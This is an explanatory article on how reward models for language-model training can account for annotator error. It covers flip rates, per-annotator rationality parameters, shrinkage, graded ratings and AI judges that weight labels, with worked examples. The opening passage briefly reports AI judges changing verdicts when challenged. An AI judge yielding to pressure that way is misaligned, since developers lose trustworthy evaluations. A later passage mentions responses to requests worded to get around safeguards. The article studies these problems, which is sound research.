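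These challenges, like the swaps in Wu's human experiment, came after the first answer, so the results don't measure the error rate of training labels. The pressure result matters more if a prompt reveals which response the developer hopes will win, or if someone challenges a verdict before the system records it. The models Wu tested are no longer among the strongest, so the rates may not apply to current judges.

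Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested language models as judges and found that the models agreed with one another more than people did, perhaps because the models share biases. The models' labels matched people's choices moderately well, but poorly matched people's ratings of how much better one response was than the other. Developers can check AI judges with the same repeated, reordered and known-answer items they use for people.

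## How can a reward model let the error vary?

Developers can give a reward model a separate flip rate or rationality parameter for each annotator, each pair of responses or even each label. When its assumptions about error are right, such a model can recover rewards that a single error rate distorts. But it needs more data, and when people disagree because they want different things, it can treat one side's preferences as mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested these models on errors they added to the data themselves, so their results are weak evidence about how well the models work with real annotators.

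### One flip rate for every label

The simplest correction assumes that every label has the same known flip rate, ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this rate into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If L(label) is the usual loss for the recorded label and L(reverse) is the loss for the opposite one, they minimise

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reverse})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

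This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the usual loss on the original labels. If response A gets a share P of the labels against response B, minimizing this loss is the same as fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a corrected share of (P − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example, A's true reward was 2 higher than B's, and A got 73% of the labels after 20% of them had flipped. The fitted gap now depends on the flip rate the developer assumes:

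| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 96% | 3.10 |
| 30% | 107% | No upper limit |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves the gap too small, but assuming too high a rate can do more damage, because once the corrected share passes 100%, training widens the gap for as long as it runs. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds part of the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it. With ε at 20%, it would fit a gap of 0.56 here, so it makes the model less confident without correcting for the flips.

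Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. The reviews' average sentiment score was 0.99 with the correction, as high as with clean labels, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. They knew the flip rate because they had created the flips. For Anthropic's comparisons, they tried four rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the most accurate predictions of held-out labels. That is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but it doesn't measure the flip rate, because the held-out labels contain errors too.

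A single pair isn't enough to estimate the flip rate, since 73% of labels favoring the better response also fits a reward gap of 0.99 with no flips. Pairs in which one response is obviously better are more informative. If the better response never gets more than about 80% of the labels, however bad the alternative, the flip rate is probably about 20%.

### A separate β for each annotator

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each annotator's reliability together with the rewards. In their model, annotator s prefers A to B with probability

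$$\sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

where β runs from 1 for the most reliable annotators, through 0 for people who answer at random, to −1 for people who tend to choose the worse response. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the βs and estimating the rewards. Since choices alone can't fix the scale of the rewards, the algorithm also rescales them to a standard spread. It doesn't need questions with known answers.

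Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, gives each annotator a flip rate instead. The difference matters on easy pairs. An annotator with a β of 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 92% of the time when it is 5. An annotator with a β of 1 and a flip rate of 23.5% also picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 1, but only 76% of the time when it is 5. A low β therefore suits people who find close pairs hard. People who sometimes don't read the responses also get easy pairs wrong, so a flip rate suits them better.

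Neither formula can represent a habit such as choosing whatever is on the left. According to Shejole and colleagues, a 2019 model called FactorBT can, because it assumes that an annotator sometimes judges quality and otherwise responds to irrelevant features, such as screen position. It estimates how strongly each feature sways each annotator. But the developer has to decide beforehand which features are irrelevant, and that is much harder for length than for screen position, where it is easy.

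All of these models need annotators whose comparisons overlap, either directly or through a shared reward model. Otherwise, an annotator who happened to get difficult pairs could look careless. The convergence proof by Shejole and colleagues assumes that annotators and items are matched at random, but a platform that sends hard questions to specialists violates that assumption. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scores annotators by how often they match the probable true preference, and describes the score as fair to people who get many ambiguous pairs. That seems only partly right, because when there are two possible answers and the estimate for a pair is evenly split, the pair pulls the annotator's score towards 50% whichever answer they give.

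Each annotator also has to label many pairs. Even if a developer knew the true gap was 1 on every pair, 20 comparisons from someone with a β of 1 would give an estimate of β with a standard error of about 0.5. The 95% interval would run from roughly 0 to 2, so the developer could barely distinguish a typical annotator from someone who guesses.

### Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average

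Statisticians usually deal with small samples like this by combining each person's own estimate with the group average. This is called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate.

Suppose annotators' true βs have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the β estimated from one annotator's labels alone is 0.4. With 20 labels, V is about 0.25 and ω is 0.26, so the combined estimate is 0.84. With 200 labels, ω rises to 0.78 and the combined estimate falls to 0.53. The developer avoids dismissing someone after only 20 comparisons, but will also be slow to notice an annotator who is careless.

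Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to ratings on a 100-point scale. People use such scales differently, so Raj predicts each person's rating from a shared reward model as

$$\text{rating} = a_j \times \text{reward} + b_j$$

and shrinks each person's slope a and offset b towards the average. For 1,394 people in PRISM, this cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 points with one scale for everyone to 23.3. Separate scales without shrinkage achieved 23.7, so most of the gain came from letting people differ. Raj also checked whether demographic groups could replace individual estimates. Of six characteristics, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's offsets.

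The method did not improve predictions of which of two responses a person would prefer (accuracy was 68.3% with and without it). The formula implies this, because adding an offset or multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change which response scores higher. Much of the improvement came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they contained no information. The correction also made predictions worse with two of three reward models from the Llama family. Raj's results support using shrinkage to calibrate ratings, but Raj did not estimate β, so the results don't show whether shrinkage works for it.

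### When a minority looks unreliable

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a brief answer to a detailed one by 2 units of reward, and the other 20% prefer the detailed answer by 2. Everyone has a β of 1. The brief answer gets 73% of the labels. It would get the same share if everyone preferred it by 2 and a random 20% of the labels were flipped.

Ordinary training gives the brief answer a reward 0.99 higher than the detailed one. The majority's labels alone would have produced a gap of 2, so the minority's labels reduce it. Robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% raises the gap back to 2, and so does a separate β for each annotator. With separate values, the model fits best when the majority's β is 1 and the minority's is −1, the value that Shejole and colleagues describe as adversarial. The minority's votes for the detailed answer then count as evidence for the brief one. If the developer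 doesn't allow negative values, the minority's β falls to 0 and their labels have no influence.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes the opposite interpretation of a split vote, in which each annotator has a fixed preference. The split then reflects the share of the population that holds each preference, and none of it is error.

Repeated comparisons can help distinguish a settled minority view from carelessness. A developer can also check whether someone's β is low on every kind of prompt or only on some kinds, such as political ones. Liu and colleagues describe models in which β depends on the type of prompt or on the annotator's background. Making β depend on background is risky for the reason above, since a group with different values could end up with a low β.

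A reward model can also estimate different rewards for different people. This means deciding whether the model should serve the average user, a particular group or each individual, which Liu and colleagues regard as a more basic problem than fitting a richer model. Estimating rewards for new users is also hard. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that, for a simplified transformer, choices alone can be insufficient to infer a new person's rewards, and they find that response times help.

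### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Error also varies between items. Annotators often say how much better one response is, which can help estimate the error on each item. In the small repeat study of AI responses, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses these ratings by dividing the possible reward gaps with thresholds. If a rating covers the range between thresholds ζ₁ and ζ₂, an annotator gives that rating to a pair with gap Δ with probability

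$$\sigma(\Delta - \zeta_1) - \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_2)$$

Training estimates the thresholds together with the rewards. Suppose they are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values when B is better:

| Rating | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 12% | 50% |
| A better | 26% | 32% |
| A slightly better | 24% | 11% |
| About the same | 20% | 5% |
| B better by any amount | 18% | 3% |

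The random error has the same spread on every pair, but each label now contains information about the size of the gap. An ordinary label for A always fits better with a wider gap, while "A slightly better" fits best at a gap of 1. Earlier methods set the numbers by hand. One treated "slightly better" as a 75% chance that A is preferable and "significantly better" as a 95% chance, which amounts to guessing a flip rate for each rating.

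*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares the learned thresholds with three such methods, using two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. The best version beat all three in seven of the twelve combinations, a modest advantage. With one base model, the average margin on wrongly ordered pairs was 0.5, compared with 3.8 under ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Some of that difference may come from a change of scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep the rewards small as well.

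Learned thresholds largely correct for a shared habit of exaggerating. When the researchers moved every rating by one level, accuracy hardly changed. But the model applies the same thresholds to everyone, so an annotator who readily says "significantly better" will affect the rewards more than a reserved annotator with the same preferences. And an annotator who believes a confident falsehood may sincerely rate it "significantly better."

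### Flip rates that depend on the pair

If annotators don't say how strong their preferences are, a developer can try to predict which pairs they will get wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair x its own flip rate:

$$P(\text{label}) = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p), \qquad \varepsilon_x = \sigma(w \cdot h_x + w_0)$$

Here p is the probability of the label without flips, h is a list of features of the pair, and w and w₀ are numbers that training estimates. The features cover the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and their current rewards. A label with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training. Above 50%, training moves the rewards in the opposite direction to the label. For example, if the estimated flip rate is 80% and p is 30%, training moves the rewards in the opposite direction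 by about 30% of the usual amount.

The method did much better than the alternatives on simulated label flips. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgments, a small model trained this way ordered 71% of test pairs correctly, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 54% for the best of the other methods. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79%, 65% and 67%.

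These conditions were unusually favourable because the flips followed a rule that the method could learn. Xu and colleagues generated the flips from the same kinds of features that their method can use, and flipped a label whenever its calculated probability exceeded 80%. They made the test harder by letting the correction use only the length features, but length was part of the rule. Real annotators' errors may depend on things the features don't capture, such as whether the annotator knows the subject.

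The features are also the same whichever response the rater preferred. The method can learn that labels are less reliable when two responses differ greatly in length, but not that a label favouring the longer one is more likely to be wrong. It is therefore poorly suited to handling an ordinary bias towards length.

Xu and colleagues' method is also somewhat circular. They prove that their estimates of the flip rates converge if the rewards are already accurate, and that the rewards are accurate if the flip rates are. In practice they start with the flip model, relying on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, leaving out this step lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%. If the early rewards already favoured confident answers, the correction could treat accurate labels as errors and reverse them.

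### A range of rewards for each response

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, the instructions and random error. They prove that, when developers choose pairs at random, ordinary training ranks responses by their average chance of winning against the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

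Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and prefer other content by 1 unit, while the other 20% prefer the grant information by 10 units. On average, the grant information is better by 1.2 units. But if everyone picks what they prefer, the other content gets 80% of the labels and a reward 1.39 higher.

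To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of rewards for each response. If the distributions are normal, with means m and standard deviations s, the probability of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something outside the data affects how people judge a response. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Without seeing which instructions applied, the model detected the conflict between the two aims. Scoring responses cautiously, by penalising those with a wide spread, made it much less likely to prefer responses to harmful requests that a user had worded to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

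The model needs each kind of response to appear in many comparisons, though it needs no information about individual annotators. An 80–20 split on a single pair could come from a small difference in means with a narrow spread or a large difference with a wide one. The spread also combines disagreement with error, since both count as hidden context. Choices don't record how much someone cares, so the model can't learn that low-income students value the grant information ten times as much as the others value leaving it out. Penalising a wide spread could even make things worse for those students, because the grant information is what people disagree about.

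### Asking an AI judge which choices are biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every label. An AI judge estimates the probability, D, that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and then

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. This makes β 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5, so β is close to 1 or 0 unless D is near the threshold.

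They used two collections of questions designed to provoke known biases, such as anchoring on a first diagnosis or misjudging probabilities. BRU has 205 questions, and CogBias has about 29,000 test cases. The researchers reduced each question to an unbiased answer and a biased one. No annotators took part. The researchers simulated their labels, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times for each time they marked the unbiased one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and a language model on its rewards. On CogBias, the language model chose the unbiased answer this often:

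| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model chose it 42.4% of the time. On BRU, the figures at three to one were about 10% with β fixed at 1 and 49% with the judge. The 49% was also better than the untrained model's result, but with only 21 test questions that improvement could be due to chance. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or setting it at random, did not help on either dataset.

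The method succeeds because β depends on which response the annotator chose. If β were the same for both possible labels of a pair, and labels favored the biased answer three to one, the biased answer's reward would be higher by ln(3)/β. Lowering β would widen that gap, and no positive β could reverse it. Horter and colleagues found a similar result on BRU. When they based β only on the question, the language model chose the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with β fixed at 1.

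If each answer has its own β, three biased labels with a β of 0.05 count for less than one unbiased label with a β of 0.95, and the unbiased answer scores about 2.6 higher. But β is then a weight on the label and no longer describes how people choose. When the unbiased answer scores 1 higher, the formula gives a 72% chance of choosing it and a 49% chance of choosing the other answer, which adds up to 121% instead of 100%.

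The weights come from the judge, so its assessment of which answer is right affects the rewards. On CogBias, the judge compared both answers and picked the more biased one. When one answer is correct and the other contains a well-known fallacy, this is nearly the same as picking the wrong answer. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores for the biases it usually got backwards. They compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so we can't tell whether the simulated preferences added anything to the judge's verdicts.

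Results for individual biases support this interpretation. On all 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method improved the language model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points. On the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate, it improved accuracy by at most one point. With β fixed at 1, the language model was already choosing the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time, so it had almost no room to get worse. The second result is therefore weak evidence for Horter and colleagues' conclusion that a poor judge does no harm. If the judge got the example above backwards, the biased answer would lead by 4.9 instead of 1.1.

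Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and argue that they override people only where psychologists have long shown that people reason badly. That defence is fair for questions about probability, but annotators mostly rate advice, explanations and writing. On those tasks, a judge that favours a cautious tone could mark down every annotator who doesn't.

### The same labels under different error models

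A small invented dataset shows how much the choice of error model can matter. In it, two groups of annotators compare responses that differ only in accuracy, and one group also compares responses that differ only in warmth.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the accurate response over the inaccurate one | 88 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Chose the warm response over the cold one | Not asked | 73 of 100 |

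If everyone has a β of 1, the accurate response gets 150 of 200 labels, so accuracy is worth ln(150/50), or 1.10. Warmth is worth ln(73/27), or 0.99.

The groups differ too much on accuracy for chance to explain it. Suppose the developer assumes that both groups want the same things but gives each group its own β, with an average of 1. Group 1's log-odds of choosing accuracy are 1.99 and Group 2's are 0.49, so their βs are 1.61 and 0.39, and accuracy is worth 1.24. Only Group 2 judged warmth, and its log-odds of choosing it are 0.99. Because Group 2's low β means its choices are noisy, those log-odds now imply a stronger preference, and warmth is worth 0.99/0.39, or about 2.5.

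Alternatively, both groups may choose equally carefully, but Group 2 may care less about accuracy. Accuracy is then worth 1.99 to Group 1 and 0.49 to Group 2, which again averages 1.24. Warmth is worth 0.99 to Group 2, and the developer has to guess its value to Group 1.

Now the reward model has to score an accurate but cold response against a warm but inaccurate one:

| Assumption | Accuracy | Warmth | Higher reward |
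|---|---|---|---|
| Same β, same preferences | 1.10 | 0.99 | Accurate response, by 0.10 |
| Different βs, same preferences | 1.24 | 2.52 | Warm response, by 1.28 |
| Same β, different preferences | 1.24 on average | 0.99, if Group 1 agrees | Accurate response, by 0.25 |

Letting β vary reverses the order and makes the difference much larger. It fits the labels perfectly, but so does assuming different preferences, so the developer can't use fit to choose between them. A separate flip rate for each group fits the labels slightly worse. Group 2's rate must be at least 34% to explain its answers about accuracy, so the warm response should get no more than about 66 labels. It got 73, though a difference of that size could be chance.

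The developer could learn more by asking Group 1 about warmth. If Group 2 is simply less careful, about 98 of 100 people in Group 1 should choose the warm response. If the groups are equally careful and value warmth equally, about 73 should. A result near 98 would favour the model with different βs, although a group that cared four times as much about both qualities would give the same answers.
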